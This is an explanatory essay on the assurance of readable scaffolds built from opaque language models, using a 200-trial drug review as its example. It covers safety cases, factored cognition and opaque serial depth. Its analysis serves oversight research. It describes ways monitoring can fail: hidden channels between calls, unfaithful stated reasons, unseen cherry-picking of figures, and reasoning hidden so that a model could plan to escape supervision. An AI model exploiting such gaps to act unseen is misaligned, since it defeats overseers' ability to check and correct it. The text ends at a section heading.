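# Readable Systems Built from Opaque AI Models: How Much Assurance They Give and What They Cost

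## What a legible scaffold is and why it might give assurance

Large language models are programs that take in text and return more text, and they get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of writing. Engineers can look at every number inside one, but nobody can yet explain how those numbers produced an ordinary answer. Anyone who wants to use such a model where mistakes hurt people therefore has two unattractive options: trusting it because it has done well so far, or waiting for a model that people can understand from the inside.

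To build a legible scaffold, a developer breaks a task into many small pieces, sends each piece to a model as a separate request, and joins the answers with ordinary software and intermediate results that a person can read. The models remain opaque, but a person can follow how their answers lead to the final result. Supporters believe that being able to follow these steps can justify relying on the system. Doubters reply that most of the work still happens inside the models, where nobody can inspect it.

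### The running example: 200 drug trials

Suppose a health agency wants to find out from 200 published trial reports whether a drug lowers blood pressure and what harm it does. The agency's developers write five questions to ask about each report: how many patients took part, what the comparison group received, how much blood pressure changed, how many patients dropped out, and how many had a serious side effect. They send a language model 1,000 requests, each containing one report and one question, and the model returns a short answer with a supporting sentence copied from the report. A short program sorts the answers into a table of 200 rows and five columns. Twenty more requests each give the model ten rows of the table with their supporting sentences, and the model grades the quality of each trial's data and gives a reason. The final request contains the table and the grades, but none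 of the reports, and the model returns the conclusion.

The language model in this system is an *opaque component*, a model whose outputs anyone can see but whose internal computation nobody can explain. A *call* is one request to a model and the answer it returns. The trial reviewer makes 1,021 calls, all of them *bounded calls*, which means the developers have limited the text each one receives, the length of its work, and its tools and permissions. For example, each of the 1,000 extraction calls receives a single report, can run to a few hundred words at most, and has no access to the web.

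The *scaffold* is the ordinary code, task breakdown and message formats that determine which calls the system makes and what passes between them. Its *decomposition* is how it divides the task among separate calls, here extraction, grading and conclusion. The *record* is everything readable the system writes between the request and the final answer, here 1,000 answers with their quoted sentences, the table, and twenty sets of grades with reasons.

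Someone at the agency can use the record to trace a sentence in the conclusion to the column it is based on, pick a suspicious cell and compare the quoted sentence with the report. But she cannot find out why the model used the blood pressure reading from week 12 when the report also gave one for week 24. The system has *system-level legibility*, meaning that a person can follow how the calls led to the result, but not how each call reached its answer.

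### What assurance asks for

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system meets a stated claim in a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. Both definitions require reasons for the confidence. A manager who has used the trial reviewer for a year without trouble may well feel confident, but she has assurance only if she can say why the next review should go as well as the earlier ones.

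Engineers usually set out such grounds in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarizes it as a precise claim, some evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also requires a stated scope within which the argument holds. In the usual procedure it describes, the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

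Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to conclude that following design rules did not make companies think through the dangers of their own systems. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that an adequate safety case is so hard to write and review that the process can produce false assurance. They find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

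Definitions vary a little. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives two: Clymer and colleagues ask for a rationale that the system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, while Buhl and colleagues ask for an argument that it is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Both tie the argument to a setting, which suits a system that does one job. For the trial reviewer, a claim might be that on published reports of randomised trials of blood pressure drugs, the system misjudges whether the drug works in fewer than one review in a hundred, and that it can do nothing except write a conclusion.

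Testing alone would be a slow way to support even that modest claim. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a hundred, the agency would need about 300 representative reviews without an error, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Each review needs 200 reports that experts have already reliably judged, so the test set would contain 60,000 reports. For an error rate of one in 100,000, the agency would need about 300,000 error-free reviews. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue more generally that testing alone cannot support very high confidence, so classical assurance also requires a thorough understanding of how the critical components work inside. They note that people consider this understanding infeasible for AI components.

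A legible scaffold is one response to this gap. A single review yields 1,000 extraction answers that a person can mark right or wrong against the reports, so the agency can test the small steps with far less effort than the whole. Engineers can also understand the scaffold, even though they cannot understand the model inside it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that attention has wrongly shifted from the safe use of AI to "safe AI". Some working engineers take a similar view. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner advises colleagues to "box it in and prove it". Another, who works on telecoms infrastructure, wants one AI system to produce the guardrails and a separate one to produce what they guard, much as software firms keep testers apart from developers. But boxing in the model does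 not remove the difficulty that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, because the call that writes the trial reviewer's conclusion is a critical component and is still opaque.

### Three designs that resemble it

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. If such a model receives all 200 reports in one call, it may well produce pages about sample sizes and dropouts that look much like the trial reviewer's record. But the model has every report available while it writes, and its conclusion can depend on any of them in ways the written reasoning leaves out. In the trial reviewer, the final call receives only the table and the grades. A detail that reached neither cannot affect the conclusion unless the model absorbed it in training, which is quite possible for a well-known trial. The readable text in a scaffold therefore limits what can influence the conclusion, though imperfectly.

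Interpretability researchers try to explain the model itself by finding what its internal numbers represent and how they combine. If they succeeded, a safety case could rest directly on how the model works. A scaffold does not explain the model's internals. The two approaches work well together, because there is less to explain when a model only copies a number from a report than when it weighs the evidence from 200 trials.

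The alternative to a legible scaffold that developers are most likely to choose is a free-running agent. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path of the calls, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. The trial reviewer is a workflow that combines what the guide calls sectioning (independent subtasks run in parallel) and prompt chaining (each call processes the output of an earlier one, and code can check the result in between). An agent given the same 200 reports and a search tool might open thirty of them, skip the rest as repetitive, find a press release and write its conclusion. It would leave a log, perhaps a very readable one. But an assessor would have to judge each log afresh, whereas she can examine the trial reviewer's fixed steps once, before anyone uses it.

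Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that they cost more and can compound their errors. Its guide also describes a middle pattern, in which a central model breaks down the task at run time and hands the parts to other model calls. The commentary *Workflow vs. Agent* observes that many real systems mix scripted steps with steps that a model chooses. Such a mixture can still leave a clear record, but the assessor can't be sure that the next run will have the same structure as the one she examined.

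### Where the idea came from

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano proposed this process as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgment, and hoped that AI systems which approximate it would stay faithful to that judgment. He did not know whether such systems could be as capable as the models inside them, and he suspected that a more cautious Hugh would make the system more trustworthy but less capable.

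The research organisation Ought turned the thought experiment into a programme called *factored cognition*. Ought (2018) wanted to know whether people can answer difficult questions by breaking the thinking into small pieces for individuals who do not know the big picture. By then it had built two open-source prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, to try this out. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the hope with a thought experiment of its own. Suppose you have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and you may delegate 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy has 15 minutes of its own but works so fast that you have its answer at once. If every copy also has 100 copies, you have 10,100 helpers. Ought left open which tasks would remain out of reach even then. It also had a practical motive, because people who think in small explicit steps produce data from which a model can learn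 to perform those steps.

By 2022 language models could perform many such steps without special training, and the question became how to supervise them. The Factored Cognition Primer, a tutorial by Ought, calls a system process-based if its developers break the task into reasoning steps that people understand and supervise directly. In an outcome-based system, developers optimise the whole system end to end and supervise only the final results. In an April 2022 essay, Ought illustrated process-based trust with the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. They had no long series of similar telescopes to judge from.

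The essay's main example is a literature review, and the trial reviewer was developed from it. To decide whether to take iron supplements, a person clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study concerns a similar population, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none remain, she relaxes the question and searches again. Ought gave two reasons for supervising such a process. First, for long-range questions, such as the effects of a vaccine over decades, outcome data are expensive or impossible to get. Second, if developers do not optimise for an outcome score, a capable system has no score to game.

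The essay also explains how a readable design can stop being readable while its layout stays the same. MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, has three networks that look like meaningful parts, one of them apparently a model of the game. Because its developers trained all three together to maximise reward, the parts need not represent anything that a person would recognise. The same could happen to the trial reviewer. If the developers trained all its calls jointly on whether the final conclusions pleased the experts, the number in the "dropouts" column might drift towards whatever helped the last call produce a pleasing text. Ought expected strong pressure in this direction, since end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. An assessor therefore needs to know how the developers trained the calls as well as how they connected them.

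In February 2023 Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed a stricter programme under the name Cognitive Emulation. It set out to build "predictably boundable systems" instead of general AI with the right goals. The proposal uses the word Magic for computation that nobody understands. Some Magic is unavoidable, on this view, but developers should use as little as they can and always know where it sits, in the way that the programming language Rust makes programmers mark the passages where its usual memory guarantees do not hold. A finished system has to meet five conditions:

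1. Its building blocks are understandable.
2. It does not contain so much Magic that nobody can put bounds on its capabilities and consequences.
3. People understand it well enough to be sure that its behaviour will not shift suddenly.
4. Its abilities stay roughly within the human range, and when it fails, it fails in ways that people know from other people.
5. A careful user can direct it to many useful tasks without dangerous results.

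The trial reviewer fails the first condition because every call goes to a large general model. In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Conjecture said it meant to avoid ever larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes and end-to-end optimisation. It granted that the resulting systems would be less powerful than a superintelligence, and said this was the point. Outsiders could judge little beyond these conditions, because Conjecture withheld most technical details, saying that other companies were racing towards powerful AI.

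A commenter on the original post challenged a different part of the case, Conjecture's appeal to long human experience of building beneficial and safe systems within the range of human ability. The commenter denied that people have this skill, arguing that nobody seems to know how to build a corporation whose leaders will not race for dangerous technology. Even organisations devoted to AI safety had joined the race, the commenter added, citing Conjecture's own remark about it as evidence. This objection does not affect the technical conditions, but it weakens the inference from "within the human range" to "safe". Another concern is that if the bound keeping a system in that range consists of limits on memory, computing power or communication between parts, whoever operates the system can raise them.

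Eric Drexler, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, reached a similar structure from nearly opposite premises. His *open agency model* is an alternative to seeing advanced AI as one opaque agent with internal goals and plans. People supply goals as prompts, generative models propose many plans, other models criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the selected plan in small increments, under budgets and schedules. The plans are written descriptions because other components have to act on them, and there is good reason to reject one that is badly explained. *Role Architectures*, Drexler's follow-up, has people choose between the plans and adds that one model may be able to fill different roles with only a change of prompt. Models will occasionally make serious mistakes, so no single proposal, evaluation or action should carry high stakes.

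Unlike Conjecture, Drexler allows arbitrarily capable models to fill any of the roles. Critics of this line of thought argue that if every part is weak, the system cannot do the work people want advanced AI for, but if one part is strong enough to do that work, controlling it is as hard as controlling any other powerful opaque model. Much depends on what a single model call can do unobserved, and on whether the models serving as critics are independent of the models they criticise.

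### The argument in six premises

Christiano, Ought, Conjecture and Drexler wanted different things from readable structure, but a safety case for a system like the trial reviewer needs roughly the same premises whichever of them inspired the system's design.

1. One call can do little that the record does not show.
2. The record shows what the system in fact used.
3. Sound steps make a sound whole.
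4. Checkers do not fail together with what they check.
5. The parts act only through declared channels.
6. Someone can read enough of the record.

If all six hold, an assessor can accept the system for a defined use without understanding the models inside it.

If an extraction call could work out, unobserved, what the whole review was for and form a view of the drug, it could shade its figures to match, and the table would still look in order. Premise 1 rules this out by claiming that one call has too little capacity for that much hidden work. Researchers measure this capacity as *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of dependent computing steps a system can perform without passing through something readable. The premise resembles what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, in which the developer claims that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Premise 1 concerns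 a single component, and it gets harder to defend as models improve.

A call's stated reasons can be wrong even if the call does little hidden work. For example, a quality call might give a trial a low grade and cite the high dropout rate, when the grade actually depended on the drug manufacturer's name in one of the quoted sentences. The record would be easy to read but would give the wrong reason for the grade. A record is *faithful* if it shows the considerations the system actually used, and premise 2 requires faithful records.

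The conclusion can also be wrong when every step is right. Companies sometimes publish the same trial more than once. If 30 of the 200 reports describe patients who already appear in other reports, the review will count those patients twice even if all 1,000 extraction answers are correct, because none of the five questions covers overlap. The fault is in the decomposition, which the developers wrote. Any reader can inspect it, which is an advantage of the design if someone thinks to check.

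Premise 4 matters because the 20 quality calls in the trial reviewer go to the same model as the 1,000 extraction calls. If that model often confuses a standard error with a standard deviation, it may do so when it extracts the number and again when it grades the trial. Calls have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. When such errors are common, a second check adds much less than it appears to.

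Premise 5 concerns influence that bypasses the record. The trial reviewer's calls return text, which code passes to fixed places. If the developers also gave the calls a shared file or an e-mail account, the parts could affect one another, or the outside world, in ways that an assessor reading the prompts and answers would not see. Ordinary software controls most of these channels, so this premise depends less than the others on what the model is like.

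At 200 words per answer, the 1,021 calls of one review produce over 200,000 words, about as much as two novels. A record that nobody reads gives no assurance, however faithful it is. Premise 6 is therefore about people and their time, and it allows for sampling and for tools that help readers find important passages.

The agency can tolerate more doubt about the premises if a panel of doctors will check the conclusion against the largest trials anyway, and less if a regulator will act on it directly. Doubts also add up. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the six premises should be only about 74 per cent sure that all of them hold, if she treats them as independent. If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere between 70 and 95 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that all six hold under independence, she must be more than 99 per cent sure of each. If a premise fails,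 the system may still be safe, but she has lost this reason for thinking so and must rely on testing or a narrower use instead.

### The analogy with institutions

People already depend on systems with opaque parts. Nobody can read the brain of a surgeon, a pharmacist or an accountant, so hospitals and banks rely on written orders, second signatures, separate duties and audits. *Role Architectures* makes this comparison explicitly, stating that every large undertaking so far has involved people in roles much like those of the open agency. Conjecture turned the comparison into a test, which requires that a developer be able to replace the people in any scheme with its AI systems without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

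In some respects a scaffold is easier to supervise than an office. Its developers can withhold a document from a model call and be sure that the call does not receive it, whereas colleagues in an office may share information informally. The developers can also keep every message and rerun a call with one word changed to see whether the answer changes, which an auditor cannot do with a clerk.

The analogy is weakest where it relies on what we know about people. Conjecture itself says that the benefit comes from long familiarity with the conditions in which human thinking works reasonably well, and nobody has comparable familiarity with language models. A commenter on *Role Architectures* also warned that human organisations are an imperfect guide to such structures.

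Much of the trouble comes from using copies of one model. If a thousand clerks each read one passage, their mistakes would differ somewhat, and many would cancel out or be noticed by a colleague. In the trial reviewer, one model answers all 1,000 questions, so a single flaw can bias the whole table in the same direction. The model's speed also makes such errors harder to catch in time. A human team would spend weeks or months on 200 reports, and a supervisor might notice a problem in the second week. The trial reviewer could fill the table before anyone had read ten answers.

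Institutions also work partly because their members have something to lose. A pharmacist who falsifies a chart knows as she writes it that she is risking her licence and livelihood. A model call ends when the model returns its answer, so nothing the agency does afterwards can penalize it. The developers and the agency are still liable, which gives them a reason to check the model's work, but that pressure does not act on the model itself.

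## How much one call can do unseen

The developers of the trial reviewer have limited the resources each call can use and what it can reach through tools and permissions. Premise 1 depends on a third limit, that the model can do little computation without leaving a readable trace. Ordinary software enforces the first two limits, and an assessor can check them in the code. How much computation the model can do unseen depends on how its maker built and trained it, and the agency has no setting to control this.

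A call can be tight in one of these senses and loose in another. An extraction call with no tools and a 200-word answer may use the largest model available, which can do a great deal within a single step. An agent with wide permissions may run on a small model that writes a line of text after every short step. A reader could follow its work closely, but the agent could still delete the agency's files.

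A scaffold can keep a model's answer and discard the reasoning the model wrote first, which makes the call look smaller than it was. Suppose each extraction call writes 3,000 words of reasoning and then a 60-word answer. If the record contains only the answer, the assessor sees one small step where the model took thousands. The discarded reasoning might have compared the report with other trials of the same drug, or worked out what the review was for. So the developers' limit of a few hundred words has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer. Otherwise they have to store the reasoning, which would add three million words to a record that already has over 200,000.

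A model call that writes only a short answer still does some work that never appears as text. Researchers have found a way to put an upper bound on one aspect of that work.

### Counting the steps between readable text

Almost all large language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. The first layer receives the text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer changes the numbers that represent the tokens and passes them to the next, and the last layer produces one new token. Software adds this token to the text and runs the stack again. One run of the stack is a *forward pass*. A frontier model's stack probably has around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*.

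Within one pass, results move up through the model's layers but not back down. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than one pass offers, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token and read it back in on the next pass. Researchers call this written working a *chain of thought*. A token carries much less information than the model's hidden numbers. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, picks each token from a list of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. In a model 4,096 numbers wide, the hidden numbers for one token hold more than 65,000 bits, at 16 bits per number.

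Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (Google DeepMind, 2026) turned this observation into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, using complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They describe a model as a *circuit*, a diagram of gates connected by wires that carry numbers. Each gate adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a fixed function to one number. The *depth* of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

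Depth measures how long the computation must take even when any number of operations can run in parallel. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a million numbers need only 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count using a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

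- In the first hidden layer, each unit has only one input, so it needs one step to multiply and one to apply the function. That makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs at once (1 step), adds four products (2 rounds) and applies the function (1 step). That makes 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs (1 step) and adds the products (2 rounds). That makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the hidden layers had 1,024 units each, the network would have over a million weights, but its depth would rise only to 25, because each of the two sums would take ten rounds instead of two.

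Different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that computes it. They also limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table listing every possible input with its answer would make any function look shallow. Nobody can search through all circuits to find the shallowest one, but any circuit that computes the function within the size limit gives an upper bound on the depth, and the published figures are such bounds.

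Finally, the researchers mark the points in the circuit that a person could read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the longest path between one marked point and the next. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs a very long computation, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, because every pass begins and ends with tokens.

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the calculation, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can draw on at most 512 tokens of text, and each of these layers has depth 169. The other four draw on the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and each has depth 181. Input and output add 48 steps, for a total depth of 4,490. The totals for the larger models are 6,206 (4B), 8,754 (12B) and 11,662 (27B). The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth.

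Depth matters because complexity theorists widely believe that shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that a longer computation solves easily, including planning a sequence of actions under uncertainty. A model confined to one pass should therefore struggle to do much planning. But these results concern how the required depth grows as problems get larger, so the agency can't use them to determine what fits into 4,490 steps.

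### Which text counts as readable

A depth figure depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they find at a point, or asking whether training pushed the model to produce human-like text there. They concede that both methods involve judgement.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter rule later in 2026. For Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a point is readable only if it is *natural-language-rooted*, which requires three things:

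1. The model learned to produce human-understandable material at that point during pretraining, its initial training on a vast amount of human writing. Code, structured data and images also qualify.
2. The developers did not add outputs without such a meaning. A model with a few thousand extra symbols, which it learned to use as it liked, fails.
3. The developers did not change the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data.

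They add that these conditions rule out training that traces errors backwards through the tokens and adjusts the tokens as if they were continuous numbers, because the adjusted values would soon stop matching the words' meanings.

The two groups disagree about some designs, such as one in which the model passes on a weighted mixture of several tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call this readable, because the mixture consists of ordinary tokens and one study found that only a few paths matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because no human text contains such mixtures. Their third condition also excludes text that only encodes the hidden state. A developer could train a model to turn its hidden numbers into a block of text that looks like writing, and then recover the numbers from it. The agency could drift towards this by accident if it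 trained the calls jointly, which is the danger that Ought illustrated with MuZero.

For a standard transformer, the depth by the Redwood count is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token), S is the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Four of the sums in a layer run over the width or a small multiple of it, and one runs over the text. The 17 consists of seven steps for a shorter sum over about 128 numbers, two more steps because one of the four sums runs over four times the width, and eight for everything else.

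For a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens of text, the base-2 logarithm of the width is 12 and that of the text length is 17. Each layer therefore contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, and the whole pass has a depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920. Doubling the width would add 240 steps, doubling the text length would add 60, and doubling the number of layers would double the total.

Suppose the same model performs 1,000 steps of *latent reasoning*, in which its hidden numbers go from the top layer straight back to the bottom one and it outputs no token. Meta's COCONUT is one example. The chain has no readable point along the way, so its depth is 1,000 × 4,920, or 4.92 million. A model would need 60,000 ordinary layers to reach that depth.

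These numbers can't be compared with the Gemma 3 figures above, because the two papers allow different gates. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so a multiplication, an addition and the function that follows can share one gate. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954 by this count and 4,490 by the other. The tiny network's depth falls from 9 to 1, because its output depends on a single input number and one gate can compute any function of that number. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, uses another method and counts about 400 serial operations in a pass of GPT-3, while the formula above gives about 8,000. Ratios between models are meaningful only if both figures come from the same method.

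### What depth implies for a scaffold

The trial reviewer's calls exchange only text, so its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, 4,920 with the example model, whether the agency reviews 200 reports or 20,000. Sheffield and colleagues reach the same result for models that store notes as text, summarise their own history as text, or write to other models. A developer can therefore add calls without lengthening the unread computation, which is the strongest point in favour of premise 1. Splitting the task more finely helps by restricting what each call receives, but it doesn't reduce the depth, because even a call with one trivial question runs through all 60 layers.

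The bound no longer holds if the calls can exchange something other than text. In the table below, the example model makes one unread pass per call in the chain.

| How the calls are connected | Longest unread chain | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 pass | 4,920 |
| Hidden numbers passed from extraction to grading to conclusion | 3 passes | 14,760 |
| A hidden memory that all 1,021 calls use one after another | 1,021 passes | about 5 million |

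The hidden memory is by far the worst, and it gets worse with use. If the agency kept it for the next review, the chain would continue from there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the depth of a system with such a memory cannot be bounded by the model's size or the length of its text. Counting how often the system writes to the memory would give a bound, but they expect it to be too high to reassure anyone.

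Hidden messages seem almost harmless in the table because the reviewer has only three stages, so they only triple the depth. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure for this case, the largest amount of computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. If the trial reviewer's calls exchange only text, each group is a single call. If they exchange hidden numbers, all 1,021 calls form one opaque system with roughly a thousand times the computation of a single call. They warn that once developers have models with deep latent reasoning, connecting them in this way may be easy.

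An agency might introduce a hidden channel without realising it. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that OpenAI's own test harness for its GPT-6 Astra model preserves "opaque reasoning state between requests". Astra scored 99.9 per cent with that harness on a set of puzzles where it scored 62.7 per cent with the default one. The state could be ordinary text that the provider does not show to customers, in which case the formal depth would not change. But for an assessor who can't read that text, the unread chain runs through every pass that produced it. The same applies to discarded reasoning. If an extraction call writes 4,000 tokens that nobody keeps, the chain is 4,000 passes long, or nearly 20 million steps, though each pass feeds only one token into the next.

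### What a depth figure leaves out

Depth counts steps, and a model needs few steps to use what it has already learned. For a well-known trial, the model may have learned other authors' verdict on the drug in training, and leaning towards that verdict takes one association and no planning. Sheffield and colleagues apply their argument to tasks that need a long series of dependent steps, such as devising and revising a strategy to escape supervision, and they accept that a model could do some bad things without such a series. A low depth therefore makes it hard for an extraction call to work out an elaborate scheme unobserved, but the call could still skew a figure.

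It also gives little information about work that a model can do in parallel. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* (2026), which compares Astra with other models when they write no reasoning, distinguishes serial tasks from parallel ones. Following a long series of table lookups is serial because each lookup needs the result of the one before, while counting how many sentences in a list have eight syllables is parallel. In the trial reviewer, choosing the most flattering of 1,000 blood pressure readings would be a parallel task, and ten rounds of comparison would be enough. The model could therefore easily cherry-pick in one pass, so the agency has to look for cherry-picking by checking answers against reports.

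A model can also learn to do more with the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues describe a training method that teaches a model to perform several steps of its written reasoning in one pass. Less of the reasoning then appears as text, though the number of layers, and so the depth, is unchanged. Something similar happens without any special method as models improve. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent frontier models increasingly combine several facts within a single pass. An extraction call that the agency tested one year could therefore do more unseen work the next, after a model upgrade, at the same depth.

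Finally, training sometimes turns a model's reasoning into private jargon that nobody can read, but the Redwood rule still counts the text between passes as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose the rule because they wanted a figure that a company can calculate before it trains a model. They considered requiring legible text but decided against it, with some hesitation, because companies would then have a reason to train the text to look like clean English, and it might no longer reflect the reasoning behind it.

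Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test for this problem that replaces the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase that means the same to a human reader. If the model then does worse, it may have been using something in the wording that people do not see, although unfamiliar phrasing can also cause a drop. Sheffield and colleagues point out that frequent paraphrasing makes a model much more expensive to run. It would cost little in the trial reviewer, because the developers only need to reword the short messages between calls.

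Depth can also overstate how much reasoning a model can do unseen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from China, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers performs two balancing calculations of 100 steps each, or 12,200 steps in total. But each calculation involves only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these steps a flaw in their definition.

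### Models that already reason partly out of sight

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, shows how much can depend on what counts as readable. Most language models write one token at a time, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a set of hidden numbers that a person can't read directly.

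If the hidden numbers count as unreadable, all 48 revisions form one chain. Engels and colleagues calculate that its opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model (21,235). If the material between revisions counts as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's figure. The higher bound is a worst case that assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large.

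To find out which figure is fairer, the team replaced the hidden numbers with a version that kept only the model's most probable tokens for each position. Performance on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall when they kept tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. Even at the first revision, more than 85 per cent of these tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near that position. The hidden numbers seem mostly to represent guesses about the final text. Engels and colleagues admit that this doesn't settle the matter, and that a different training method or much more reinforcement learning could make the hidden numbers harder to interpret. Under the Redwood rule, DiffusionGemma still has high depth, because nothing in its pretraining tied those numbers to human language.

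In one experiment, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so the finished text omitted a digit that the answer depended on. A scaffold that used this model would have to store the intermediate revisions as well as the final output.

The most public dispute about depth concerns Astra. In early September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built part of the model as a *looped transformer*. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* that this design runs the same block of layers several times in a row, feeding the block's output straight back into it without producing text in between. The design is attractive because it can save computing power; Kahn cites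 studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less. For the example model, running the whole stack twice before each token would raise the depth from 4,920 to 9,840.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that do not depend on such architectural changes.

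If the statement is accurate, Astra runs far fewer steps than the millions that latent reasoning makes possible. Arike (2026) finds the statement reassuring for that reason in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, and does not think 32 layers run twice are inherently harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, similarly notes that looping adds hidden computation before the next token, just as extra layers or a larger model would.

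It is hard to build a safety case on the statement, though, because OpenAI has published neither figure, and an outsider learns only the ratio of two unknown numbers. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs state their models' depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. They also think OpenAI's earlier models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They estimate that ordinary growth in computing power would double depth only every three to four years. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues consider this consistent with greater depth but say the cause is unclear.

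Before the Redwood paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, one of its co-authors, raised a different objection, that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose number of loops OpenAI has set low for now and could easily raise. The concern has some basis, since Arike describes an experimental looped model called Huginn that ran up to 64 loops in use, although its developers trained it mostly with fewer. But he also cites a literature survey, which he had a language model write and mostly did not check, suggesting that larger looped models have used fewer loops, with two in the largest so far. Nobody outside the companies knows whether many loops would help a model of Astra's size.

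Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has asked specialists in circuit complexity how low a limit on depth must be to be useful. He reports that they agree it must be very low, and he calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Arike takes this to mean hundreds of layers, which is not far above what frontier models already have. Arike also co-wrote a study of the tasks that models can complete without writing any reasoning, measured by how long the tasks take people. Its results on open models suggest that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the length of these tasks. On that estimate, doubling the number of layers doesn't look like a small change, because it would make the tasks about six times as long. Arike has little confidence in the exact number and expects repeated layers to add less than new ones.

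For the trial reviewer, the agency could use an open model instead of relying on a company's assurances, since anyone can calculate the depth of a published design. Sheffield and colleagues know of no open model that writes out its reasoning and has a depth above 17,000 by their count. If the agency prefers a closed model, its safety case should name the model version, state the highest number of loops the provider may use, and lapse if either changes. Either way, the agency still has to measure what the model can do in one pass. It could turn off the written reasoning, give the extraction calls reports in which the drug's or sponsor's name has been changed, and check whether the extracted figures change.

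## Whether the intermediate text records the real reasoning

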